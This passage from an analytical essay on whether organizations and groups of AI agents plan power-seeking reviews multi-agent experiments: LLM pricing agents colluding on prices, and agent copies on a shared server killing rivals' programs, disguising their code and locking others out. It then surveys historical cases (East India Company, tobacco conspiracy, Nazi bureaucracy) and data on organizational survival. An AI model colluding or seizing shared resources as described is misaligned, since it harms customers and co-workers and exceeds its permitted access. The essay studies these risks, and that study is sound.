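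To simulate groups too large to run directly, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible memory, and let simulated agents choose with those probabilities. They tested models from four companies on eleven pairs of words, and compared an agent's choice before it had any memories with the word on which groups of 24 agreed. Sometimes the group exaggerated the agents' initial preference, sometimes agents that started out neutral nearly always agreed on the same word, and sometimes the group settled on the word its members had at first been less likely to choose. Groups of the models Qwen and Phi agreed on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agreed on "his", although single agents of all four had almost the same initial tendencies.

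You can't tell from an agent's first choice how it will react to experience. Suppose agents start with word A slightly more often, but drop it after one failed match and keep using word B after several. After many encounters, most of them will be using B.

Larger groups were more predictable. Luck in the first rounds can decide which word wins in a small group, but it matters less as the group grows. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time will give a majority of heads only slightly more than half the time in 11 tosses, but almost always in 100,000. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that agreed on "African" rose from 63 to 72, 98 and then 100 percent as the groups grew. The size beyond which the result was certain ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case, single Llama agents preferred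 "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay".

Flint and colleagues explain the certainty with an equation for a group so large that luck averages out:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k. The first term removes agents whose memory changes when they meet somebody, and the sum adds those who arrive in state k, where Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. The equation has no random terms, so a large group's starting point determines how it changes. If the state in which everybody uses the same word is stable, a few agents who switch to the other word will soon switch back.

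The group returns to its word after a disturbance much as a ball in a bowl returns to the bottom after a push. This is weak evidence that the group wants the word, because it has no model of the world and no way to pursue the word if circumstances blocked it. The experiment does show that testing one copy of a model, or even a group of 24 copies, can lead an observer to predict the wrong outcome for ten thousand. The simulations used only copies of the same model choosing between two words, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a mixed group doing more complicated work.

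### Sellers that match prices

Gode and Sunder's random traders had no memory of past trades, so no seller could punish another for cutting prices, but AI sellers with memory can. Suppose three of them each pay 10 per unit for a product, and 300 customers each buy one unit each round from the cheapest seller, as long as the price is no more than 15. If all three charge 15, each sells 100 units and earns 500 a round. A seller that charges 14.99 takes every customer and earns 1,497 that round. But if the other two then cut their prices to 10, it earns nothing afterwards, whereas three rounds at 15 would have earned it 1,500. High prices can therefore last without an agreement, as long as each seller expects the others to retaliate.

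*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews experiments in which fairly simple programs, learning by trial and error from only their own past profits, came to charge more than competitive prices. It also cites evidence from German petrol stations that where two firms competed locally, their margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

Language models already know something about business, so they may not need a long period of trial and error. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a test by Fish and colleagues of whether the models would reach high prices without being told to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that, in other experiments, language models colluded under many different instructions and that they may do so faster than programs that learn from scratch.

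Most of this research involves only two sellers, and collusion gets harder as their number grows. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, used three to eight sellers in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Every seller paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the experimenters removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

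Anthropic calls both results collusion. The first clearly is, but matching prices alone would not prove collusion, because sellers of identical goods also charge the same price when competition has driven it down to cost. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how high the prices were, and Anthropic does not report this for the sellers that could not talk. The evidence that AI sellers reach high prices without an agreement therefore comes mainly from the experiments with fewer sellers.

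Sellers that agree on a minimum price come close to having a group goal, though each knows the plan and follows it for its own profit. Sellers that do not communicate need no joint plan. One could test whether they behave as a single monopolist by raising the wholesale price for some of them and checking whether the group's prices change as a monopolist's would.

Such groups may also be less united than they look. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* argues that differences between sellers make high prices harder to sustain, since an impatient seller gains more from undercutting now and cares less about retaliation later. Copies of one model hardly differ, which may have made collusion easier in Anthropic's market, but their similarity could also hurt them. In a repeated game like the one about sharing and grabbing, Anthropic's agents all grabbed at the same moment even though they could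 talk, and everyone's earnings fell. A single agent that controlled all the players and cared about their joint earnings would not have done that. In another experiment, agents competing for a computer system with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million job requests in one run, and the system accepted 117 of them.

### Seizing control of a server

Anthropic's team also saw agents take power deliberately. It gave three copies of a model the job of rewriting the same program on a shared server, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Agents wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs, disguised their own code as a rival's, and in many runs locked the others out of the server. Newer models reached a truce more often. With Mythos 5, one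 of Anthropic's strongest models, 98 percent of the 120 runs ended in a truce, although some of these agents locked out their rivals before relenting.

This is close to the instrumental convergence that Carlsmith described. The three agents had different goals, and control of the server would have helped each of them. The transcripts also answer the question that the hide-and-seek experiment left open, because the agents wrote down their reasons before acting. One noted that revoking the others' access would stop them from deploying their versions, and weighed this against the harm to possible colleagues. But the planning took place inside individual agents, and examining one of them would have revealed it. The three together gained no power, because each agent could gain control only by taking it from the others.

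### The agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof

The largest known team of AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a flow that starts out smooth could reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published the team's proof that it can, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the team had about 10,000 agents working at once.

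OpenAI's staff chose the problem and directed the search. They assigned groups of agents to all the open Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, and to a few others. Agents could communicate only within their own group. For Navier–Stokes, the staff told some groups to try to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to try to disprove it. A group of nearly 100 agents then took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other problems, and gave them the new solution to build on.

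They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on in new instructions. The group that succeeded had received such instructions and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form that a computer could check. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. Patel (2026) estimated in the interview *Noam Brown* that a person thinking full time would need about 4,000 years to produce as much.

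So people set the aim and the overall plan of the search, but it is less clear who planned the proof. OpenAI does not describe any roles within the successful group, or say whether some agents directed others. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on multi-agent systems, told Patel that they are less efficient than one agent thinking for longer, because no single agent has all the context, and that there isn't yet good science on how such large teams work.

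This makes it likely that the knowledge behind the proof was spread across many agents, like the knowledge behind the Boeing 787. But one agent could still have held an outline and handed out the steps, just as an aircraft's chief engineer can direct the work without knowing how to make every rivet. OpenAI could check by tracing the main ideas back through the messages, or by rerunning part of the search without the agents that had sent the most influential instructions. If the remaining agents could carry on with the same strategy, the group would be a distributed planner, at least for the mathematics.

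In one Anthropic experiment, 45 agents had identical instructions to look for security flaws in 15 software projects and could share what they learned on a forum. They built their own tools and came to specialize in different types of flaw without anybody assigning the work. But groups of agents can have trouble pooling scattered knowledge. In another experiment, Anthropic divided the facts needed for a decision among four agents, so that the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong choice. With most models, the groups chose correctly only 17 to 36 percent of the time, while one agent with all the facts almost always got it right. Groups of Mythos 5 reached about 85 percent, so stronger models may be better at using what other agents know.

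No matter how the 10,000 agents divided up the mathematics, they showed no sign of choosing their own goals. OpenAI's staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes from work on other famous problems.

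## Historical cases: who planned the harm

The agents and volunteers in these experiments worked on tasks that others had set, usually for no more than a few hours or days. Real organizations have pursued their own business for decades, with their own money and sometimes their own armies, and a few have done enormous harm. Historians and courts have argued over who planned the harm done by the East India Company, the American cigarette manufacturers and the Nazi state. These harms differ greatly in kind and scale, and comparing how they came about does not equate them.

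### The East India Company in Bengal

In 1600 Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants a charter to trade with Asia. Two and a half centuries later their company controlled most of India, either directly or through dependent rulers. In the eighteenth century its shareholders elected 24 directors, who sent instructions to governors in Calcutta, Madras and Bombay. A letter took about six months to arrive, so the directors usually learned of a war long after it had started, and their orders took months more to reach India.

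In 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured Calcutta after a quarrel over the East India Company's fortifications and its employees' abuse of their trading privileges. Officials at Madras sent an expedition under Robert Clive, which retook the town. Clive then joined a plot by some of the nawab's bankers and commanders to replace him with one of his generals, Mir Jafar. At the battle of Plassey in June 1757, Mir Jafar kept his troops out of the fighting, and Clive won. The new nawab paid very large sums to the Company, and to Clive and other officers personally. When he could not keep up the payments, Company officials replaced him with Mir Qasim, who went to war with the Company because English private traders refused to pay duties. The Company won at Buxar in 1764, and the next year the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa.

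The directors had not ordered the coup and heard of it only months afterwards, but Clive understood well what he had won. In 1759 he wrote to the minister William Pitt that the Company could easily make itself sovereign in Bengal, but that this might be too much for a trading company and the government might want to take it on. The letter shows strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense, though only on the part of one man. Even Clive had no plan to conquer India. In 1765 he told the directors that going much further would be absurdly ambitious.

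In the late 1760s the East India Company's directors told their officials that Bengal, Bihar and Orissa were all they wanted in that part of India. They warned that one acquisition would lead to another until the Company could be safe only by subjugating the whole country. Their warning proved fairly accurate over the next eighty years, although they were nominally in charge of the Company.

The East India Company's directors wanted revenue from Bengal. From 1767 the Company owed the British government £400,000 a year in return for keeping its Indian revenues, and its shareholders expected high dividends. In 1769 and 1770 famine struck Bengal. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, estimated that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, and reported that the Company had still collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768. Nobody had planned a famine, but officials in Bengal who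 could have acted differently kept collecting revenue even though they knew people were starving.

Parliament tried to take control with the Regulating Act of 1773, which made Hastings governor-general, with a council that could outvote him, and provided for a supreme court in Calcutta. According to Banglapedia's *Pitt's India Act, 1784*, a majority of the council consistently opposed Hastings, and corruption remained as rampant as before. *Hastings's Administration* adds that Parliament had made the government and the court independent powers without defining the limits of their authority.

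In the 1784 Act, Parliament put the directors under a board of ministers and called schemes of conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". The governor-general now needed permission from London to start a war unless an enemy had attacked or was preparing to, but in practice he himself judged whether an enemy was preparing to attack.

Lord Cornwallis fought Mysore from 1790 to 1792 and, with his allies, took about half its territory. Lord Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, conquered the rest, defeated the Maratha powers and took Delhi. He also relied on treaties that required Indian rulers to pay for Company troops stationed in their lands. A ruler who could not keep up the payments might have to give up territory instead, as the ruler of Awadh did in 1801. Officials could defend each treaty as a precaution against the French or a hostile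 neighbour, but each new frontier gave the Company new neighbours to guard against.

Wellesley did plan for British supremacy in India, and he was open about it. The directors resented the cost of his wars, and he went home in 1805, but his successors gave back only a little of the territory he had taken. In 1844 the directors recalled Lord Ellenborough, whose government had annexed Sind the year before, but Britain kept Sind. Removing a man who had planned a conquest did not change the conditions that made conquest attractive to his successor. Personal greed was only one of these conditions, since the Company still expanded under Wellesley after Cornwallis had raised officials' salaries and stopped administrators from trading on their own account.

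### Whether the Company was ever only a trader

On this account, the Company gained an empire through local plans that no one had combined. In *The Company-State*, Philip Stern (2011) disputes the picture of merchants who stumbled into government. He quotes the historian Thomas Macaulay, who in 1833 thought it very strange that a society of traders should run an empire when it seemed as little suited to the work as the Merchant Tailors' Company.

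Stern argues that the East India Company had been a kind of government all along. *The Company-State* describes how it collected taxes, looked after public health, made war and planted colonies well before the middle of the eighteenth century, while its leaders wrestled with questions of authority and sovereignty. According to *Reviews in History*, the book challenges the old idea that the Company became an imperial power hesitantly and barely consciously, by arguing that the ideas and structures needed for territorial expansion existed before Plassey. Edmund Burke made a similar point in 1788 when he called the Company "a state in the disguise of a merchant", as *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* notes.

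There is also good evidence of early ambition in London. In 1687 the directors told their officials to build enough civil and military power, and raise enough revenue, to found an English dominion in India that would last for all time. The Company was then at war with the Mughal empire. It lost, and had to ask the emperor's pardon and pay a fine.

Stern's argument seriously weakens the story of innocent traders, because the Company already had soldiers, courts and tax collectors when Clive needed them. But governing Madras did not amount to planning to conquer Bengal. The directors of 1687 wanted dominion and failed to get it, and the Company gained a great deal more of it in the 1760s against its directors' wishes. The earlier directors left behind powers and habits that officials in India could later use for their own purposes.

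The British state shared responsibility for the Company's last conquests. Raianu (2025) notes in a review of Stern's later work that *The Company-State* ends in the early nineteenth century, when the national state was taking over the running of the empire. By then, British ministers could have forbidden further wars more effectively than the directors could, but they often chose not to.

### The cigarette makers' agreement

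By contrast, the planners in the American tobacco industry are easy to identify. On 15 December 1953, the chief executives of all but one of the major cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, two studies linking smoking to lung cancer had made them fear for their industry's survival. With the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, they formed the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to insist that nobody had proved that smoking causes disease. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that the firm's head, John W. Hill, had persuaded them to support science rather than shun it, and to use research to sow doubt.

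The tobacco companies also agreed not to compete on safety. A federal appeals ruling, *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (D.C. Circuit, 2009), quotes a planning memorandum by their public relations firm, according to which no company would claim that a filter or better tobacco made its brand less likely to cause "you-know-what". Without this agreement, one company might have won customers by admitting the danger and selling a less dangerous cigarette, and the others would have had to follow. The agreement did not hold completely, because the companies later sold low-tar brands to worried smokers as the healthier choice.

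On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the United States. It presented the link between smoking and lung cancer as an open question that needed more research, a position the industry kept for more than forty years.

In 1999 the United States government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two trade organizations under a law aimed at organized crime. After a nine-month trial with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* a scheme to defraud smokers in most of the areas the government had alleged. The government had not proved, for example, that the companies deliberately held back less hazardous cigarettes.

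Kessler also separated the early years from the later ones. Between 1953 and 1964 the evidence against smoking grew, but scientists had not yet reached a consensus. The Surgeon General's report of 1964 represented one. So an executive at the Plaza Hotel could perhaps have doubted the studies honestly, though Kessler found that the companies' internal documents already recognized the link in the 1950s. It is much harder to believe this of his successors. The appeal ruling gives many examples of what people inside the companies wrote or were told, and what the public heard:

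| Subject | Inside the companies | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | Philip Morris's head of research gave its president information about the risk | Two years later, in 1971, the president denied on television that there was any |
| Cancer | Reynolds scientists called the presence of carcinogens in cigarettes well established | Twenty-eight years later a Reynolds advertisement called the link with disease an open controversy |
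| Nicotine | A Reynolds research report said in 1991 that the company was basically in the nicotine business | Philip Morris's president compared the attachment to cigarettes with a liking for Gummi Bears |
| Light cigarettes | A 1978 memorandum at British American Tobacco said most habitual smokers make up for a weaker cigarette | Manufacturers promoted low-tar brands as a reassurance about health |

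The tobacco executives wanted to keep selling cigarettes, not to kill their customers, but deaths were a foreseeable consequence, and they hid it. People were already smoking heavily before 1953, so the executives' plan explains why the harm went on for so long, but not how the habit began.

Institutions kept the strategy going as people retired. The research committee became the Council for Tobacco Research, and a second body, the Tobacco Institute, handled much of the publicity. Executives from the manufacturers sat on both boards. The council also paid for "special projects" meant to produce friendly results and expert witnesses. When secondhand smoke became an issue, the manufacturers set up a new, seemingly independent centre to fund research on it. Lawyers helped maintain the arrangement, and Kessler wrote that they had played "an absolutely central role", as quoted in the Los Angeles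 Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.

The appeal judges upheld Kessler's finding that the joint enterprise was distinct from each of its members and had worked as a continuous unit despite changes in personnel. The enterprise came close to meeting Pettit's conditions for a group agent, because it had procedures that could deal with problems nobody had foreseen in 1953. But its planning was not very distributed, since a few senior people could see the whole strategy. The Tobacco Institute's vice-president for public relations warned its president in writing that a court might find the industry's basic position false or misleading.

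Those people could have stopped, as Liggett, one of the manufacturers, eventually did. It admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and helped the government against the others. Kessler decided that Liggett had withdrawn from the conspiracy and needed no court order to restrain it.

The companies argued on appeal that Kessler had ruled against them on a theory of "collective intent", by comparing each company's public statements with everything that anyone in the company knew. Suppose a company's laboratory finds that a new filter sheds harmful fibres, and an advertising manager who has never seen the report writes that the filter is harmless. The advertisement contradicts the company's own files, although nobody has lied.

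The D.C. Circuit doubted that collective intent was sound law, because a company's intent to defraud depends on the intent of particular employees. It did not have to settle the matter, because Kessler had also found that senior executives either knew their statements were false or were reckless about whether they were true. Under the court's view of intent, a harm like the one in the filter example would be hard to prosecute as fraud. Fraud trials tend to identify planners partly because the law requires prosecutors to look for them.

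### Hitler's intentions and the rival agencies of the Nazi state

Between 1941 and 1945 Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews, as well as millions of other people. The debate among historians over how the regime decided to do this is the most developed scholarly argument about whether a bureaucracy can reach a catastrophe without a master plan. The historians in this debate agree that the killers acted deliberately and that officials planned deportations and death camps in detail.

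"Intentionalist" historians, such as Lucy Dawidowicz, held that Hitler formed the aim of murdering the Jews early on and that the regime carried it out as soon as circumstances allowed. They point to his writings from the 1920s and to a January 1939 speech in which he threatened that a world war would bring the annihilation of the Jews in Europe. "Functionalist" or "structuralist" historians stress how the regime worked. Hans Mommsen described Hitler as in some respects a weak dictator, and wrote of a "cumulative radicalisation" in which rival agencies pushed one another to ever more extreme measures. Martin Broszat argued in the 1970s that the murder of the Jews grew at first out of local killings by officials who had deported people to places that could not or would not take them, and who then killed to solve the problem they had created.

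Much of the argument concerns what officials did before 1941. They put a great deal of effort into forcing Jews to emigrate, and in 1940 they drew up plans to deport millions to Madagascar. This would be odd if they had known all along that the aim was murder. Intentionalists reply that Hitler could be flexible about means while he waited for a war, and that his subordinates need not have known his intentions.

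No written order from Hitler for the murder of Europe's Jews has survived. He seldom put anything in writing, so this is weaker evidence against an order than it may seem. Kershaw (1993), in *Working Towards the Führer*, counts only one major policy document that Hitler composed himself between 1933 and 1945, a 1936 memorandum on the economy, which he gave to two people at the time and to a third much later. His directives were rare and vague, and he usually had someone else pass them on orally. A former adjutant said he had obtained decisions from Hitler, even on important matters, without Hitler ever asking to see the files.

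The British historian Ian Kershaw wanted to explain how Hitler, who had so little interest in governing, could be at the centre of a regime that became steadily more extreme. The cabinet had stopped meeting by early 1938. That October the head of Hitler's chancellery had to beg to see him about urgent business that had been piling up for more than six weeks. Party offices, ministries and special authorities had overlapping powers, and Hitler usually waited to see who won before taking sides.

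Kershaw took his title from a 1934 speech by Werner Willikens, an official in the Ministry of Food. Willikens told his audience that Hitler could hardly order everything he intended, and that it was everyone's duty to "work towards the Führer" along the lines he would wish. Those who made mistakes would soon notice, and those who guessed well would one day find that their work had become law. An official following this advice had to guess what Hitler wanted, act without orders and hope for approval. Because others were doing the same, an official stood out by going further than they did.

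Kershaw gives the example of Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser, two provincial governors in annexed Poland. Hitler said he asked only that they be able to report their territories completely German within ten years, and the two men competed to report it first. In May 1942 Greiser proposed killing 35,000 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis. Other officials worried about secrecy and thought Hitler should be consulted. Greiser, who had already recommended killing 100,000 Jews, answered that there was no need to ask Hitler again, since Hitler had recently told him to use his own judgement about the Jews.

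Kershaw points out that many people helped the Nazi regime without sharing its ideology. A shopkeeper might question a competitor's "Aryan" ancestry to ruin him, and a neighbour might settle a quarrel by going to the Gestapo. Business leaders wanted war contracts, and ambitious officials wanted larger departments, as bureau heads do in Niskanen's model. Their different motives led them to serve the same ends because the regime rewarded whatever it could present as serving Hitler's aims and punished much else.

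The regime had also removed restraints that might have held doctors back. Weeks before Hitler took power, the German Doctors' Association was still proposing a law that allowed only voluntary sterilization. In July 1933 the new government passed a law for compulsory sterilization. In 1939 Hitler authorized the killing of mentally ill and disabled people in a few lines on his private notepaper, and by mid-1941 the programme had killed more than 70,000.

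Hitler halted that programme's central operation in August 1941, after public unrest and protests by churchmen, but doctors kept killing patients by less visible means. So he could intervene, and officials needed him to. A review of Kershaw's biography of Hitler in The Independent says that nobody could win a dispute between agencies without his backing, and that this paralysed the administration once the war overburdened him. The London Review of Books' *Hopping in His Matchbox* says he often watched a subordinate's policy emerge and then adopted it as his own irrevocable decision. On Kershaw's account, it was hard by 1938 to see who or what could have restrained him. The army and the conservative elites might have done so earlier, but many of them shared some of his aims or expected to benefit from them.

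Kershaw also compares Hitler with Stalin, who read, wrote and interfered constantly and tried to concentrate all decisions in the Politburo. Stalin's rule killed on an enormous scale, but Kershaw finds no unstoppable radicalization in the Soviet Union, which drew back from some of its more extreme policies in the mid-1930s and survived its dictator. He thinks the Nazi regime could not have settled down in the same way. If he is right, a state with a vague goal at the top and rivals competing to serve it may be harder to stop than one whose ruler plans everything. The two regimes also differed in ideology and much else, so the comparison can only suggest this.

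Christopher Browning, who has called himself a moderate functionalist, took a position between the two schools. He found no long-standing blueprint for genocide and thought the earlier expulsion schemes were seriously meant. But he also thought Hitler took the decisive steps in the summer and autumn of 1941, when, encouraged by victories in the Soviet Union, he approved the murder first of the Soviet Jews and then of the rest of Europe's Jews. In Browning's account, local initiatives mattered because they gave Hitler proposals to approve and people ready to carry them out. Other historians date the final decision to December 1941. Kershaw's position was close to Browning's, and the Times Higher Education's *A last word on the Führer and Third Reich* calls Kershaw's earlier work moderately functionalist.

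By the end of 1941 Hitler and a large number of officials intended genocide and knew what they were doing, so on either man's account the case does not show that a bureaucracy can commit genocide without anyone intending it. It does support the claim that an organization can arrive at such an intention step by step, with its members proposing things that few of them would have proposed a few years before. Someone who looked for a detailed plan in 1935 might have found none, but would have been badly wrong to conclude that there was no danger.

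### Harm and paperwork as filters

Historians chose these cases because terrible things happened. We can use them to study how organizations cause harm, but not to estimate how often they do. An industry whose executives met in 1953, read the studies and put warnings on their products would not have faced a major lawsuit. Other chartered companies with soldiers and forts went bankrupt or remained traders, and far fewer people write books about them. To estimate how often organizations cause harm, we would need to know how many there were at the start, as with Alchian's coin-tossers.

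Knowing the outcome also affects how people read the evidence. The directors' letter of 1687 looks like the start of a plan because Britain later ruled India. If the French had won there instead, people would probably read it as bluster.

Archives overrepresent people who wrote things down and whose papers survived. The East India Company's directors had to govern by letter, so we know their hopes and worries well, but less about what their officers agreed in private. Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to hand over internal documents that they would never have published, and the executives knew this could happen. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, Judge Kessler found that eleven senior people at Philip Morris had violated an order to preserve evidence. She fined the company 2.75 million dollars and barred the eleven from testifying.

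The cigarette companies may seem to have planned more clearly than the Nazi leadership partly because of differences in the written record. A court could demand the companies' memoranda, whereas Hitler gave his orders by word of mouth and officials burned many files at the end of the war. Broszat and Mommsen may have found so little central direction partly because Hitler disliked writing. A company's strategy papers could just as easily make it look more purposeful than it was, if managers wrote them to justify what their departments were already doing.

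## Measurements over many organizations: survival, influence and coherence

Researchers can avoid the historians' bias towards disasters by tracking what happens to every organization in a population. No one has counted the harm that organizations do, but there are large samples on outcomes that should matter to a power-seeking agent. Carlsmith's list of useful means includes staying in existence and acquiring resources, so an organization that planned well in its own interest should be hard to eliminate, buy political influence where it is cheap, and grow when it can. A few researchers have also tried to measure whether organizations pursue consistent goals at all.

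### How long companies last

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, followed 26,561 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts, and as dead when it stopped reporting them. About half the companies died within ten years, which amounts to a 7 percent risk of death each year. At that rate, about one company in eight would be left after thirty years.

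A company's risk of disappearing hardly depended on its age. A company that had been listed for forty years was about as likely to disappear in the following year as one listed for ten. This held in every business sector, except that few companies disappeared in their first years in the database, perhaps because they were still spending the money they had raised from investors. Companies that were larger when they entered the database tended to last longer.

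Luck alone would not necessarily produce a risk that stays constant with age. In Alchian's coin-tossing example, one player is usually far ahead after years of play, so the risk that the game ends falls the longer it lasts. If companies built up a similar lead in money, contacts or skill, they should become safer with age, but on average the listed companies did not.

However, few of these deaths were failures. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45 percent of them, and bankruptcy and liquidation together only 8 percent. When the water-meter company Ardley bought two struggling rivals, Daepp and colleagues would have recorded two deaths, but Ardley gained the rivals' patents and customers and became more powerful. The rivals' owners may have been happy to sell. So the high death rate suggests that companies do not put their separate existence above everything else, but it does not show that power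 in an industry becomes more dispersed.

The half-life is seven years if companies still alive in 2009 are left out, and between ten and twelve if they are included. Using a death rate of 10 percent a year, which gives a half-life of about seven years, Daepp and colleagues calculated that of 100 million companies, about 4,500 would survive for a century and none for two. With a half-life of ten years, about 100,000 would survive for a century and about 100 for two. Some companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for centuries. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese company founded in 578, went into liquidation in 2006.

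Listed companies are also a select group, since most businesses never sell shares to the public. *On the Mortality of Companies* uses data on American start-ups from 1994 to 2021, with more than 500,000 companies in each year's group. It describes a "valley of death" in which young companies run out of working capital. Most listed companies are already past this stage.

### Government agencies and states

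Government agencies have a reputation for lasting forever. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman tested this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) by comparing the agencies inside American executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Twenty-seven of the 1923 agencies, about 15 percent, no longer existed in 1973.

Kaufman's method made agencies look more durable than they were. An agency that Congress created in 1933 and abolished in 1945 existed in neither of the two years he compared, so its death was not counted. Kaufman admitted the problem, and Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, add that most of his agencies performed core functions of the state, which governments seldom give up.

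Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this by starting with the agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and recording when each one ended. Of 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the end of 1997, which is 59 percent, though the paper gives 62. An agency's risk of closure was about 67 percent higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office at its creation. If one party created an agency while it controlled both Congress and the presidency, and the other party then won both, the agency was about 20 percent less likely to survive for ten years.

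Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used the same data to test the common belief that agencies become less likely to be closed as they age. They found that the risk of closure rose at first and peaked about five years after an agency began. Their explanation is that politicians need time to find out whether an agency is disloyal or incompetent, because evidence such as a scandal is rare. Agencies were also less likely to be closed when the government's deficit was high. Closing an agency costs money at first, since staff need severance pay and another body usually has to take over the work.

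Changes of party do not explain every closure. Boin and colleagues traced 63 organizations created during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, when the government was responding to the Great Depression. More than half lasted no longer than twelve years, and only 16 still existed in 2007. Of those that closed, 83 percent were ended by a Democratic president and Congress, even though Democrats had created them.

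As with companies, an agency's death often means a transfer of its work. Lewis counted an agency as dead if it lost its name, location and functions as a distinct body, even if some of its staff and work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it created a Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work. These figures are therefore evidence that politicians can break up a bureau, but much weaker evidence about whether they can shrink the state.

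Presidents do sometimes shrink the federal workforce. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *A Government in Chaos*, President Trump dismantled agencies unilaterally in the first year of his second term. Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On* (2026) reports that federal employment fell 9.9 percent, from 2,313,216 in September 2024 to 2,084,618 in January 2026. In Lewis's data, agencies created by law were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action, but that protection depends on presidents leaving the decision to close them to Congress.

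Glor (2013) reviewed the research on how often organizations die and found the highest average death rate in the American federal government, followed by the private sector. Glor had expected private companies to have the highest rates. Researchers define death differently, so the order could change with the definition, but the review does not support the idea that bureaucracies are unusually hard to kill.

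States last longer. Tanisha Fazal, in *State Death* (2007), counted a state as dead when it formally lost control of its foreign policy to another state. By this definition, about a third of the states that existed at some point between 1816 and 2000 died, most of them violently. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially vulnerable, however carefully their governments planned. Violent state death has become rare since 1945, which Fazal attributes largely to a norm against conquest that the United States supported.

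| Population | Period | Share that died |
|---|---|---|
| Listed North American companies (Daepp and colleagues) | 1950–2009 | Half within about 10 years |
| Agencies in US executive departments in 1923 (Kaufman) | 1923–1973 | 15 percent |
| US agencies created after 1945 (Lewis) | 1946–1997 | 59 percent |
| Organizations from Roosevelt's first term (Boin and colleagues) | 1933–2007 | 75 percent |
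| States (Fazal) | 1816–2000 | About a third |

Thousands of companies fail, so the kind of selection Alchian described has many cases to act on. But so few states have died since 1945 that the survivors may have lasted simply because their neighbours didn't invade during that period.

### What money buys in politics

Ardley grew partly because its lobbyists won a favourable standard. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder pointed out that companies spend much less on influence than we would expect if it were as valuable as that example suggests. Candidates, parties and other groups spent about 3 billion dollars on the American elections of 2000, when the federal government was spending nearly 2 trillion a year. Defence contractors and their employees gave about 13 million dollars, while the government bought about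 134 billion dollars' worth of goods and services from the industry, so they contributed about one cent for every hundred dollars in contracts.

If contributions bought contracts at that price, companies would compete to give more until the bargain disappeared. Most didn't give the legal maximum. Ansolabehere and colleagues also reviewed about 40 earlier studies of how members of Congress voted. In roughly three quarters of the tests, contributions had no significant effect or seemed to push votes against what the donors wanted. They concluded that most of the money came from individuals who gave modest sums because they enjoyed taking part in politics.

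But companies and other interest groups spend about ten times as much on lobbying as on campaign contributions, and some estimates of the return on lobbying are very high. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) studied a 2004 law that let multinational companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. The 93 companies that lobbied for it spent 283 million dollars on lobbying and saved 62.5 billion dollars in tax, or about 220 dollars for each dollar spent.

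This figure assumes that the tax cut would not have passed without lobbying. If lobbying instead raised the chance of passage by one percentage point, it was worth 1 percent of 62.5 billion dollars, or 625 million, which is about 2.20 dollars for each dollar spent. The figure also comes from a successful campaign, so it leaves out the companies that paid lobbyists and got nothing.

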